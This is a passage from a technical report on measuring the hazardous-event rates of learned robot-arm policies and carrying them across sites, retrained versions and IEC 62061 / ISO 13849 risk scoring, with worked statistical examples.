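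*Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) analysed 4,189 lane changes and recommends estimating return levels instead of crashes, because its crash estimates varied so much. A return level is the closest approach expected once in a given period. For the arm in the illustration, the 100-hour return level is 5.5 cm with a scale of 1.5 cm and 4.0 cm with a scale of 2.0 cm. Estimating these distances requires much less extrapolation than estimating a contact rate. Return levels are useful for comparing two versions of a policy in the same cell, but they do not give the probability needed for a risk assessment.

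### How protective stops hide the outcome

Unlike in ordinary traffic, a safety function stops a robot arm when it gets too close to a person, so the log never shows whether the arm would have hit them. That information is therefore missing for the approaches that matter most for the estimate.

Suppose the true scale is 2.0 cm, and the arm halts at 6.5 cm whenever it comes within 7 cm of someone. About 45 of 200 approaches would trigger the stop. An analyst who ignores the stop's effect on the recorded distances would estimate a scale of about 1.7 cm and a rate of 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ contacts per hour, compared with a true rate of 1.3 × 10⁻³ without the stop. If the analyst also estimates the shape, the estimated contact rate is likely to be zero, because no approach in the log came closer than 6.5 cm. Zero is the contact rate for a cell whose stop always works, so it can't be used to estimate the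 demand rate.

Survival analysis has a standard correction for this. Medical researchers use it when a trial ends before some patients have died and they know only that those patients lived at least until it ended. Here, the analyst knows only that the 45 stopped approaches would have come at least as close as 7 cm. For an exponential tail, the corrected scale is the total distance that all approaches went past the threshold, with stopped approaches counted only up to the stop, divided by the number of approaches that ended on their own. In the example, this is 311 cm / 155 = 2.0 cm, which matches the true value.

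The correction works here because most approaches end before the stop triggers. Real protective distances are much longer. In one cell that Bajrami and colleagues studied, even the shortened distance was 1.435 m. Almost every approach that could have led to contact would end in a stop at that range, and no curve fitted to the remaining data could be reliably extrapolated over the last 1.4 m.

Slowing down also distorts the record. The robot that Kim and colleagues ran at Neuromeka's factory slowed when its monitor detected something in a zone extending 30 to 60 cm beyond the table, so even before any stop, it was approaching more slowly than the policy had commanded. The log should therefore contain both the commanded and the actual speed.

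### Replaying the approach without the stop

The more promising remedy is to work out what would have happened next. The assessor can do this in a simulator:

1. Take the robot's position and speed, the policy's commands, the camera images and the person's tracked position from just before the stop.
2. Recreate the scene, disable the stop and let the policy continue.
3. Move the simulated person along the recorded path, then try several assumptions about what they would have done next.
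4. Record the closest approach, or the force if there is contact.

The first moments of the replay are the most reliable. Some policies, including the one that inserted cables at Neuromeka, compute a short sequence of movements at a time, so a log can include the movements the robot was about to make. Once the replay has used those movements, the policy needs new camera images, and the result depends on how realistically the simulator renders them.

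The person is harder to simulate. A replay could take the person's movements from the paths that Bajrami and colleagues recorded, but people may have changed course because the robot stopped. The replay would have to allow for that and for people who would have jumped out of the way if it hadn't.

Helander and Karwan describe an old Japanese experiment on reaction times, in which 11 people held down a button to raise a robot arm, which moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to let go, and the researchers allowed 1.42 seconds to cover slower reactions. In that time, an arm travels about 20 cm at 14 cm/s and 1.42 m at 1 m/s. Someone bent over a bin would probably react more slowly than a participant with a finger on the button. It is safer to record how often the arm would have reached the person if they had not reacted, and to estimate avoidance separately.

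A sample of the replays also needs checking on the real arm, with a dummy in place of the person, the stop disabled and a fence around the cell. If the real arm reaches the dummy in 12 of 50 staged approaches and the simulated arm reaches it in only 4, the replays are not yet accurate enough to use.

Replays can also supply the data for fitting a tail. In aviation, Figuet, Monstein and colleagues (2023) estimate the probability of mid-air collisions by combining random simulation with a tail fitted beyond a threshold. For robots, one could similarly replay each stopped approach many times with small variations, then fit the tail to the simulated distances. The estimate would contain errors from both the simulator and the fitted tail.

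### Do robot near misses predict robot injuries?

No published study appears to have compared near misses with injuries on the same robots, though the early literature comes close. *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982) reported that Japan's 90,000 robots had caused some accidents and many more incidents. Helander and Karwan cite a Japanese analysis of 18 near accidents and a Swedish study that found 15 accidents among 270 robots in two and a half years, or one per 45 robot-years. But the near accidents and the accident rate come from different robots in different countries, so nobody can calculate a ratio from them.

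A proper test would need near misses, injuries and operating hours from the same robots, with the near-miss definition fixed in advance. Researchers would divide the cells into groups that differ in task or layout, then predict each group's injury rate from its near misses before looking at the injury records. To pass, the predictions should have to be more accurate than a simple alternative, such as giving every group the same average rate, and the Leeds predictions might not have met that standard.

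The test takes many robot-hours because injuries are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. If a group of cells has one injury per 50,000 hours, that is 4.8 million hours, or a year's work for 2,400 robots on single shifts, and the test needs several groups. Predicting contacts instead would reduce the hours needed. At one contact per 1,000 hours, 48 robots could supply 96 contacts in a year. Injuries would then have to be estimated from the contacts using force measurements, and the robots' force sensors would have to detect every touch.

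Until someone runs such a test, an injury rate calculated from near misses is a hypothesis. Near misses are still worth logging, because a sudden rise in close approaches after a policy update is a good reason to withdraw the update, regardless of how many injuries it would have caused.

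## Carrying a measured rate to another site, task or policy version

Suppose an assessor has measured the parcel arm's hazardous-event rate in one warehouse, and the owner wants to install the same arm in another. Repeating all the trials would take months, so the owner would like to reuse the old rate, but it may not fully apply in the new warehouse. The same problem arises whenever the arm gets a new task or the developer retrains the policy.

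### Why hardware rates transfer

Engineers carry hardware failure rates from one site to another routinely. A component fails through a few known physical processes, and laboratory tests show how fast each one runs under a given temperature, load or voltage. For many electronic parts, a rise in temperature from T₁ to T₂ multiplies the failure rate by about

e^[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where E is the activation energy of the failure process, k is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. As an illustration, if E is 0.7 electronvolts, moving a part from a cabinet at 40 °C to one at 55 °C multiplies its rate by 3.3. The engineer needs a thermometer and a data sheet, but no new trials.

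A policy has no such formula. Two warehouses can have the same temperature, pace and parcels but windows that face different ways, and nobody has a curve that relates the angle of the sun to the probability of a swing. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that assessors have long used the records of older, similar systems to assess hardware. For software, they often struggle to show that two systems, or two uses of one system, are similar enough.

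### How much success rates fall

Recent tests show which changes hurt robot policies most. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a simulated household robot ran from the same 80 starts under normal conditions and again under three levels of each of several changes.

| Change | Successes in 80 runs (levels 1, 2 and 3) |
|---|---|
| None | 59 |
| Lighting | 58, 61, 57 |
| Camera angle | 59, 44, 48 |
| Starting position of the robot's base | 53, 47, 38 |
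| Blurred images | 44, 18, 0 |

Moving the base doubled the number of failures, from 21 to 42. Changing the lighting seemed to affect the total much less, but some different runs failed. At level 3, ten runs that had succeeded under normal lighting failed, and eight that had failed succeeded. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since a policy that draws random numbers can get a different result from the same start. But an assessor cares about which scenes go wrong as well as how many, and a steady success rate doesn't show that the same scenes are still safe.

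Policies also struggled with moved cameras in larger tests. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a simulated benchmark that changes seven aspects of a task, gives examples of policies misjudging an object's position after the camera moves. In *JevVLA* (2026), a baseline policy attempted more than 10,000 LIBERO-Plus tasks. It succeeded in 89% of those with new backgrounds, 86% with new lighting and 82% with rearranged objects, but only 73% with a moved camera and 65% when the robot started in a different position.

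Performance under familiar conditions is a poor guide to which policy will perform best when conditions change. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six models on LIBERO-Plus. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the best average under the original conditions but succeeded in only 40% of tasks with changed cameras. OpenPI ranked below several other models under the original conditions but was the most robust, with 85% success across all the changes.

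Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, tested three policies on two simple simulated tasks. Only π0.5 was robust to changes in lighting, with success rates of 90% to 100%, although they draw that conclusion about all three. The older π0 succeeded in 70% of runs in dim light and in none with strong moving shadows. Moving the wrist camera affected π0.5 more than moving the external one, with 60% success in the first case and 85% in the second. Success also fell from 95% to 62.5% when they scattered the objects over 30 cm instead of 10 cm.

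The few results from real robots are less reassuring about light. In *ThinkingVLA* (2026), every policy did notably worse under coloured lighting on two tasks that required picking out particular blocks. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested policies from a camera position absent from their training. On the hardest task, which involved a headphone stand, an ordinary policy trained on several views succeeded in 5 of 30 runs. A policy trained with a new method succeeded in 14 of 30, and in all 30 runs on closing or opening a laptop lid.

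All of these numbers measure task success, and Peng and colleagues' tests showed that safety violations do not necessarily change with it. The numbers are still useful to an installer, because the positions of the camera and the robot's base made a large difference in several tests, and the installer can control both. A few marker points and a tape measure are enough to reproduce the camera and base positions from the old site, though daylight is harder to copy.

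### Reweighting the old trials

If the arm meets the same kinds of scene at the new site but in different proportions, the assessor can recalculate the rate from the old trials. Suppose the developer recorded 6,000 picks and nine hazardous events at the first warehouse.

| Kind of pick | Picks | Events | Share at old site | Share at new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt parcel | 5,400 | 3 | 90% | 60% |
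| Glossy parcel, even light | 540 | 3 | 9% | 30% |
| Glossy parcel, glare | 60 | 3 | 1% | 10% |

The old rate is 9/6,000, or 0.15% of picks. The new one is

0.6 × 3/5,400 + 0.3 × 3/540 + 0.1 × 3/60 = 0.70%

which is nearly five times as high. About 70% of the new estimate comes from the 60 picks under glare, so it is much less precise than "6,000 picks" suggests.

The calculation requires a record of the scene type for each pick. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes logging every decision of a car's safety monitor with the software version and operating conditions, so that an assessor can later select the relevant records. The reliability model in *CUBICS* (2026) likewise distinguishes between situations, with a separate failure probability for each.

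With no events in the old trials, the estimate would be zero for any mix of parcels, and the assessor needs a bound instead. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derived one for nuclear protection systems. For each kind of scene i, let sᵢ be its share at the new site and nᵢ the number of event-free trials. If each kind has had at least a few trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is at most

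3.0 × (the largest value of sᵢ/nᵢ)

This is the worst case, in which all the failures the trials could have missed occur in the kind of scene the developer tested least relative to its new share.

In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, and the rarest class has six tests, a share of 0.2%. If the classes have the same shares in use as in the tests, the bound is 1.0 × 10⁻³. If the rare class instead makes up 10.2% of demands, the exact bound rises to 40 × 10⁻³. Another 300 tests of that class would have limited the rise to 2.2 × 10⁻³, and adding 300 tests to every class would have prevented it.

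Reweighting fails for conditions nobody tested. If 2% of the parcels at the new site arrive wet and the old site had none, the old picks provide no evidence about wet parcels, however they are weighted. The only safe bound assumes that every wet parcel causes a hazardous event, which at 120 picks an hour means 2.4 events an hour from wet parcels alone. Even a few trials on each unfamiliar kind of parcel can therefore lower the bound substantially. Reweighting also assumes that a glossy parcel under glare is equally dangerous at both sites, which could be false if the new site's parcels use a different brand of wrap.

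### Giving each site its own rate

An assessor with records from several sites can see how much the rate varies between them without listing any scenes. Suppose four warehouses have each run the same policy for 2,000 hours and recorded 0, 1, 0 and 7 hazardous events.

Pooling the four sites gives eight events in 8,000 hours, or 1.0 × 10⁻³ per hour, with a 95% upper bound of 1.8 × 10⁻³. This assumes that all four sites share the same constant rate. If they did, the chance that one of them would have at least seven of the eight events is about 1 in 650. The fourth site's own rate, 3.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, is almost twice the pooled upper bound.

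In the gamma–Poisson model, each site has its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution that all the sites share, and its events then follow a Poisson distribution at that rate. The gamma distribution has two parameters, a and b, which the assessor can estimate by matching the mean and variance of the counts:

1. The mean count m is 2.
2. The sample variance s² is (4 + 1 + 4 + 25)/3 = 11.3.
3. Poisson variation alone would give a variance equal to the mean, so the excess, 11.3 − 2 = 9.3, comes from differences between sites.
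4. a = m²/(s² − m) = 4/9.3 = 0.43
5. b = 2,000 × m/(s² − m) = 2,000 × 2/9.3 ≈ 430 hours

The average rate, a/b, is still 1.0 × 10⁻³ per hour, but few sites are near it. Half of all new sites would have a rate below 0.4 × 10⁻³ per hour, and one in 20 would be above 4.1 × 10⁻³. The rate to use for a fifth warehouse is 4.1 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is more than twice the pooled bound.

As a prior for a fifth site, this gamma distribution is equivalent to about 430 hours of operation with 0.43 events. The 8,000 hours at the other four sites therefore count for about a nineteenth as much as 8,000 hours at the fifth site would.

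Four sites are too few to estimate the spread well, however. If the fourth warehouse had not yet opened, the remaining counts, 0, 1 and 0, would have a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 1/3, so the fitted spread would be zero. The assessor would pool the sites, get an upper bound of 0.8 × 10⁻³, and then install the arm at the fourth warehouse, where the rate is more than four times that bound. Even with all four sites, a 95% likelihood interval for *a* runs from about 0.04 to 4. At 4, nine sites in ten have a rate between a third of the average and twice the average. At 0.04, three-quarters of sites have a rate below 10⁻⁵ and a few are extremely dangerous. The value of 4.1 × 10⁻³ ignores this uncertainty, so it is a rough guide and not a confidence bound.

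A full Bayesian version would also put a prior on a and b. Littlewood and colleagues object that few assessors can say what they believe about such parameters, and that the model suits nominally identical systems in identical environments better than most real cases. The new site also has to resemble a random draw from the same population as the measured sites. Developers usually pick their easiest customers first, which would make later sites more hazardous than the model predicts.

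### Bounding the worst case

A more cautious approach is to state how different the new site could be and calculate the highest rate that this difference allows. For example, if no kind of scene is more than c times as frequent per hour as at the old site, the new rate is at most c times the old one. In the reweighting example, glossy parcels under glare rise from 1% of picks to 10%, so c would have to be 10 if both sites work at the same pace. No value of c is large enough if the new site has a kind of scene that never occurred at the old one.

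Another version allows unfamiliar scenes but limits them to a share δ of all picks. The event probability per pick is then at most p + δ, where p is the probability at the old site. The pooled bound of 1.8 × 10⁻³ per hour is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per pick. If 1% of picks at the new site could be unfamiliar, the worst case is 1.2 events an hour, over 600 times the old bound. The bound would less than double only if fewer than about one pick in 67,000 were unfamiliar, and nobody can establish a share that small by comparing two buildings.

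An older method doesn't require classifying scenes. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts a program's reliability bound according to how much more often each segment of its code will run in the new use. This makes sense for conventional software, where an unusual input tends to trigger rarely used code. But most neural networks perform the same operations on every image, so each segment would run equally often with and without glare.

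Worst-case bounds are therefore most useful for conditions that the developer has tested and can count. For example, an assessor who isn't sure whether glossy parcels will make up 5% or 15% of the total can calculate the bound for 15%.

### What survives retraining

When the developer retrains the policy but the site stays the same, the simplest rule is to start measuring the rate again. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, read IEC 61508's conditions for past experience as equally strict, and suggest that they may be too strict. They argue that a small change rarely ruins a system, so the old record is still relevant, though slightly less so.

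They use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much of the record survives, with one more input: the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. As an illustration, take a claim of at most 10⁻³ hazardous events per hour at 95% confidence. The assessor is 90% sure that each version's rate is below 10⁻⁵, and 95% sure that retraining made the policy no worse. Converted from trials to hours, their formula gives:

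| Event-free hours with the old version | Event-free hours the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 810 |
| 3,000 | 190 |
| 30,000 | 420 |
| 100,000 | 1,120 |

An assessor who ignored the old version would need 750 hours. A moderate record on the old version saves about three-quarters of that testing, but a very long one increases the testing needed. After 100,000 clean hours the old version is almost certainly excellent, so the 5% doubt then applies to the case where the old version was excellent and the new one isn't, which the assessor's stated assumptions don't rule out.

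The saving also disappears if the assessor is less confident about the retraining. At 80% confidence instead of 95%, the new version would need about 900 hours after a 3,000-hour record, so starting again would be quicker. Salako and colleagues warn against choosing whichever statement of belief gives the best result.

It's hard to see how a developer could justify 95% confidence. For conventional software, Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar fixes have made things worse in the past. A robot developer could do the same with earlier retrainings, but only by measuring the hazardous-event rate before and after each one, which is the work the method is meant to avoid. Improved task success would not be enough evidence, because a retrained robot may place more parcels correctly but also swing over the walkway more often.

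In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, an old system fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The cautious estimate of the new system's failure probability is still 0.1, because the assessor's remaining 10% doubt could include a system that always fails. A short test lowers the estimate sharply. In a similar example, 1,000 failure-free demands bring it down to 0.00104. More testing hardly lowers it further, because the assessor has never claimed that either system fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

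They also warn against using the assessor's beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one, which is optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, after 100,000 failure-free tests, this shortcut gives an estimate of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵, while the cautious estimate is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. The shortcut is optimistic because an improved system may have gone from terrible to mediocre. A mediocre system can pass tests for a long time, whereas a terrible one soon fails, so a clean record is weaker evidence about the new system than the shortcut assumes.

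When a learned policy is retrained, measuring the hazardous-event rate again from scratch seems the right default. The developer can still use most of the site measurements of how often glossy parcels arrive, how long people spend in reach and how quickly the arm stops. But if the new version jams more often, the figure for time spent in reach has to change too.

### A procedure for a new site

Moving an unchanged policy to a new building is easier to defend. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied a driverless car that has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer, when difficult scenes make up 9% of the total instead of 14%. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones, or about eight winter scenarios for each summer one, even though conditions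 were becoming easier. The argument does not support a move to harder conditions.

For the parcel arm, a reasonable procedure is:

1. **Compare conditions.** Take the description attached to the old rate and check each item at the new site. A few days of camera recordings will show how common each kind of parcel and lighting is. List everything that the old trials did not include.
2. **Discount the old evidence.** Reweight it if the records allow, fit the gamma–Poisson model if there are several earlier sites, and use the higher result.
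3. **Run a confirming trial with nobody in reach.** Begin by repeating some of the old site's starts with the same objects, since a change in ordinary failures will show up long before a rare hazard does. Then let the arm do its normal work.
4. **Restrict use to what has evidence.** Fit blinds, send wet parcels to a manual station, and lock the cameras in position.
5. **Widen one condition at a time.** Each new kind of parcel needs its own trials first.

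For the third step, the four-warehouse model can serve as the prior, and the table shows what a trial at the fifth site would add.

| Trial at the new site | Rate that the site has a 5% chance of exceeding |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 300 hours, no events | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 300 hours, one event | 5.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 hours, no events | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |

Without data from the other sites, 1,000 event-free hours would support an upper bound no tighter than 3.0 × 10⁻³ events per hour. A short trial can easily miss a high event rate. At a warehouse like the fourth one, a 300-hour trial has a 65% chance of producing at least one event, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 860 hours.

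How fast a deployment can widen depends on how confident the assessor was at the start. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much further a system can run with a 95% chance of no mishap, given its clean record and the assessor's prior confidence that it has no dangerous faults. With 50% prior confidence, the next stage can be a fifth as long as the record. With 82% it can be as long as the record, and with 92% five times as long. Nobody can be 92% sure that a learned policy has no dangerous faults, but they note that confidence in a very low failure rate has nearly the same effect over a short early period.

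These hours are for the whole fleet, so adding robots uses them up sooner. With 92% confidence and a constant fleet, one clean year supports the next five. If the owner adds robots at a steady rate throughout, it supports only about the next year and a half. Bishop and colleagues also assume that the fleet keeps operating in the same way. Adding a second shift of the same work under the same conditions may count as widening in their sense, but delivering wet parcels for the first time does not.

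### Noticing when conditions have changed

Conditions at the site may later drift outside those tested without anyone intending it, for example when a supplier changes its wrap or a cleaner knocks a camera. Runtime failure detectors, which monitor a policy while it works, can help people notice these changes.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called FIPER that combines two scores. The first score measures how unfamiliar an observation is. A small network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs, and its error on a new observation is the score. For the second score, FIPER has the policy generate many possible movements for the same moment and estimates their entropy. A policy may have several good ways to do a task, such as passing an obstacle on the left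 or on the right, so a wide spread of movements alone is not a warning sign. The entropy stays low if the movements fall into a few distinct groups and rises if they follow no clear pattern. Because a policy can often handle something new, FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores stay high over a short period.

Requiring both scores to be high makes sense for predicting failures but is less suitable here. An assessor wants to know about unfamiliar conditions even if the policy seems to cope, so the first score alone would be more useful. Requiring both could also hide the worst cases. Under glare, the network may detect the false edge clearly and the robot may move towards it without hesitation, so the second score would stay low.

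Other detectors monitor the policy's behaviour. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, developed monitors that flag a policy when its behaviour is inconsistent from one moment to the next or its task has stopped progressing. These monitors are practical because they need no examples of failures, but they can detect a lack of progress only after something has gone wrong.

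The miss rate matters most. Thumm and colleagues tried a detector for unfamiliar inputs that missed 99.5% of failures. FIPER's calibration uses only successful runs, so its statistical guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. A developer can measure misses at the site by deliberately changing conditions, for example by turning a camera a few degrees, bringing in unfamiliar parcels or shining a lamp on a glossy one. If the detector flags 30 out of 30 independent changes, its miss rate for changes of those kinds could still be as high as 9.5%.

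## Entering the value in the risk estimate and keeping it current

Once assessors have a defensible rate in events per hour, they must convert it to a word or a score, because the usual risk estimation forms have no field for a rate. A difference of one or two points in the score can determine how reliable the protective stop has to be.

### How the common tools take the value

IEC 62061 divides the estimate into four scores. Severity (Se) runs from 1, for an injury that needs first aid, to 4, for death or the loss of an eye or arm. The others are exposure (Fr), the probability of the hazardous event (Pr) and the chance of avoiding harm (Av). Pilz's *IEC 62061*, an online guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives these scales:

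| Score | Exposure (Fr), for visits of up to 10 minutes | Hazardous event (Pr) | Avoiding harm (Av) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | At least once an hour | Very high | Impossible |
| 4 | At least once a day | Likely | |
| 3 | At least once in two weeks | Possible | Rarely |
| 2 | At least once a year | Rarely | |
| 1 | Less than once a year | Negligible | Probable |

Longer visits score one point more for exposure, up to 5. The assessor adds Fr, Pr and Av to get a class between 3 and 15, then looks up the SIL that the safety function needs. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, a Norwegian university course text, gives the matrix as follows:

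| Severity | Class 3–4 | 5–7 | 8–10 | 11–13 | 14–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (death, loss of an eye or arm) | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |
| 3 (broken limb, loss of a finger) | | Other measures | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 2 (needs a doctor) | | | Other measures | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 1 (needs first aid) | | | | Other measures | SIL 1 |

Exposure is scored against numerical limits, but the probability of the hazardous event is rated only in words, and the choice of word can change the required SIL. Two worked examples both have a severity of 3, an exposure score of 4 and no chance of avoiding harm. In a wall chart, Pilz rates the event as "possible", which gives class 12 and SIL 2. In the online guide, the rating is "very high", which gives class 14 and SIL 3. SIL 3 permits only a tenth as many dangerous failures as SIL 2.

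The limits in the exposure column describe how often people visit, and nothing in the tables justifies applying them to what the robot does. If they were applied, a rate of 4.2 × 10⁻³ events per hour, which is one event every six weeks on a single shift, would score 2. The annex with these tables is informative, even in the edition that IEC published in March 2026, so an assessor may use another method.

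Under ISO 13849-1, the assessor classifies the injury as slight or serious (S1 or S2), exposure as seldom or frequent (F1 or F2), and avoidance as possible or scarcely possible (P1 or P2). A risk graph then gives the required performance level, PLr. The probability of the hazardous event has no separate score, but if it is "low", the assessor may reduce the PLr by one level, though not below PL a. According to IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, the 2015 edition introduced this rule. Pilz's chart from July 2025 still includes it.

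The standard gives no number for "low". Its example criteria are reliability data and the accident history of comparable machines. IFA raises two problems that both apply to a learned policy. It asks how an assessor should treat new components that have good reliability figures but no practical record, and adds that software errors can also cause hazardous events.

ISO/TR 14121-2 offers risk graphs, matrices and numerical scoring. Katranis, Plahl and colleagues note in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) that these methods have subjective elements and often rely on descriptions such as "very likely" or "rare". Lundteigen shows a risk graph of this kind with three classes for the hazardous event, O1 to O3. The graph gives no frequencies for these classes, and its six risk levels do not indicate which risks are acceptable.

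### What a rate is worth in points

IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022), a technical report on the logic behind these tools, treats Pr, Fr and Av as probabilities between 0 and 1 that the tools then divide into classes. Converting a rate per hour into a probability requires choosing a period. A sensible choice is the time a failed safety function could go unnoticed, because an accident requires both a failed function and a hazardous event.

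With one test in each 2,000-hour working year, the chance of at least one hazardous event between a failure and the next test is the bracketed factor in the earlier accident formula,

1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ)) / (Dτ)

where D is the hazardous-event rate and τ is 2,000 hours. At 4.2 × 10⁻³ events per hour, this is 88%.

The matrix can be used to estimate how many points to assign to a given probability. Over most of its range, three extra points raise the requirement by one SIL, which permits a tenth as many dangerous failures, so one point corresponds to a factor of about 2.2. If a score of 5 represents certainty, each point below 5 divides the probability by about 2.2. This conversion is an illustration, because the standards' tables contain no such figures.

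| Pr | Highest probability of an event before the next test | Highest rate per hour | Event-free hours needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | No limit | None |
| 4 | 0.46 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,200 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 12,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,000 |
| 1 | 0.046 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 63,000 |

A developer needs about two years of single-shift operation without an event to lower the score from 5 to 4. Even the best possible evidence, which lowers it to 1, relaxes the permitted failure rate of the safety function only about 20-fold. This fits the earlier finding that a policy's error rate hardly affects accidents when demands are frequent. IEC likewise leaves the rate of initiating events out of the calculation for functions in high demand mode.

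### Assuming that the event will happen

The simplest approach is to assume that the policy will eventually make the hazardous motion and to always enter the highest score. A well-known precedent is IEC 62304, the standard for medical software development, which stated in 2006 that if a hazard could result from software not behaving as specified, the probability of that failure "shall be assumed to be 100%".

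The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, criticises the over-protection this caused. Software that recommends a drug dose has no hardware around it to catch an error, so if the assessor assumes that it nearly always shows the wrong dose, the risk is almost never acceptable, however good the software is. The institute quotes Georg Heidenreich, a member of the standards committee, who says the assumption was meant only for classifying software, not for judging whether a risk is acceptable.

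The 2015 amendment kept the assumption only for classification. Under IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), software is in class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if measures outside the software keep the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it is in class B if the possible harm is a non-serious injury and class C if it is death or serious injury. A manufacturer can add an external safeguard, such as hardware or an independent software system, and then reclassify the software.

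That is close to the usual arrangement for a robot arm, where a certified stop limits the harm an uncertified policy can do. Assuming the worst about the policy is therefore much less of a burden than it is for a dosing program. Exposure and avoidance still count, and the assumption affects only how reliable the stop must be. If the true score is 3 and the assessor enters 5, the class rises by two points. For an injury of severity 3, that raises the SIL in about two cases out of three. A higher SIL may require a second channel or a more expensive scanner. Many cells where people and robots work together need PL d anyway, so the assumption may add no cost there.

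The assumption is more burdensome for a walking humanoid, because a better stop function does not make its balancing policy more reliable. Keeping everyone out of falling distance is excessive if the robot almost never falls, but few owners have the evidence to show this.

As the Johner Institute argues, a single test with the correct output refutes the assumption that software fails 100% of the time. But a robot makes so many attempts that even a small failure probability matters. The institute suggests that new software should fail in at most one use in 100 if its developers follow good practice and their tests run nearly all of its code. At 120 picks an hour, that would still allow 1.2 failures an hour. Code coverage is also weak evidence of reliability for a neural network that performs the same operations on every image.

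### Choosing a class by judgement

Most assessors choose a word for likelihood that seems to fit. Katranis and colleagues write that people often name lack of experience as the biggest obstacle to assessing robots that work with humans, and assessors have even less experience with learned policies.

If an engineer watches a new robot for 80 hours over two weeks and sees no hazardous motion, the lowest upper bound the data support is 0.038 events per hour, or 75 a year, which scores 5 in the illustration above. If the engineer instead describes the frequency as "rarely", it scores 2. For an injury of severity 3, that three-point difference always lowers the requirement by one level. The cell then gets a safety function that is allowed to fail dangerously ten times as often, and the file contains no number that a reviewer could challenge.

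An engineer can also set the value too high. Someone who has just seen an alarming swing might enter 5 for a policy with a long and otherwise clean record. This is less serious than setting the value too low, but it gives the developer no reason to collect evidence.

Judgement is still necessary to decide whether two sites are similar or whether events could be missing from the log, but it is a poor substitute for the count.

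### Entering an upper bound from evidence

The third option is to calculate an upper confidence bound and convert it to a score. Anyone can check the calculation, and more evidence improves the result. The average rate is not a safe substitute because, if no events have occurred, it is zero whether the robot has run for one hour or 10,000. A robot would therefore get the lowest score after a single hour without an event.

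The bound is too cautious for good policies that are new. After 300 hours without an error, a policy that errs once in 100,000 hours gets a bound of 10⁻² per hour, the same as a much worse policy that ran error-free for 300 hours by chance. A developer with fewer than about 4,000 hours will enter 5 whether they calculate the bound or assume the worst.

The score can still give false assurance, because the bound applies only to the conditions and policy version in the log. For example, a score of 2 based on 28,000 clean hours is no longer justified if the developer has since retrained the policy.

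### An order for deciding

These positions fit together if the assessor works through them in order:

1. **No data.** Enter the highest class. Under ISO 13849-1, do not use the reduction for a "low" probability.
2. **Data from other conditions.** Discount them for the differences between the sites, tasks or versions, and enter the resulting bound. If the new conditions include anything that the old record does not cover, treat that part as having no data.
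3. **Direct data.** Enter the upper bound for this policy version in these conditions, not the average.
4. **In every case,** list the safeguards that were active while the data were collected, and credit each of them only once.

The order is deliberately unequal. Missing evidence always leads to a higher class, so a developer cannot benefit from failing to look.

### Crediting each safeguard once

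IEC requires the assessor to estimate the probabilities without assuming that the safety function works. Using an uncorrected log from a working cell breaks this rule, because the protective stop was active the whole time.

Suppose the arm crossed into a worker's area twice in 1,500 hours, and a scanner stopped nine more swings on the way there. If an assessor enters two events and then specifies the same scanner as the safeguard, the assessor credits the scanner twice for preventing the other nine. The correct count is 11, which raises the upper bound from 4.2 × 10⁻³ to 1.2 × 10⁻² per hour.

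Accident histories lead to the same mistake. Suppose 50 similar arms behind PL d interlocks have caused no injuries, so the owner calls the probability "low" and fits a PL c interlock to the next arm. The PL d interlocks may be the reason nobody was hurt, in which case the owner is using their success to justify a weaker one. IFA guards against this by requiring that the comparison machines have identical risks and safeguards, and that the reduced PLr not fall below theirs.

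When scoring avoidance, the assessor may count only physical ways of limiting the harm, such as room to step back. IFA gives the example of rollers that cannot trap the operator's hand in normal operation but could reverse after a control fault and draw it in. Likewise, a policy that usually slows down near people should not get a better avoidance score for doing so. If people were present during the trials, the measured rate already includes that behaviour.

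Self-tests already lower a safety function's PFH, so the assessor should not count them again by shortening the period used to convert that rate into a probability.

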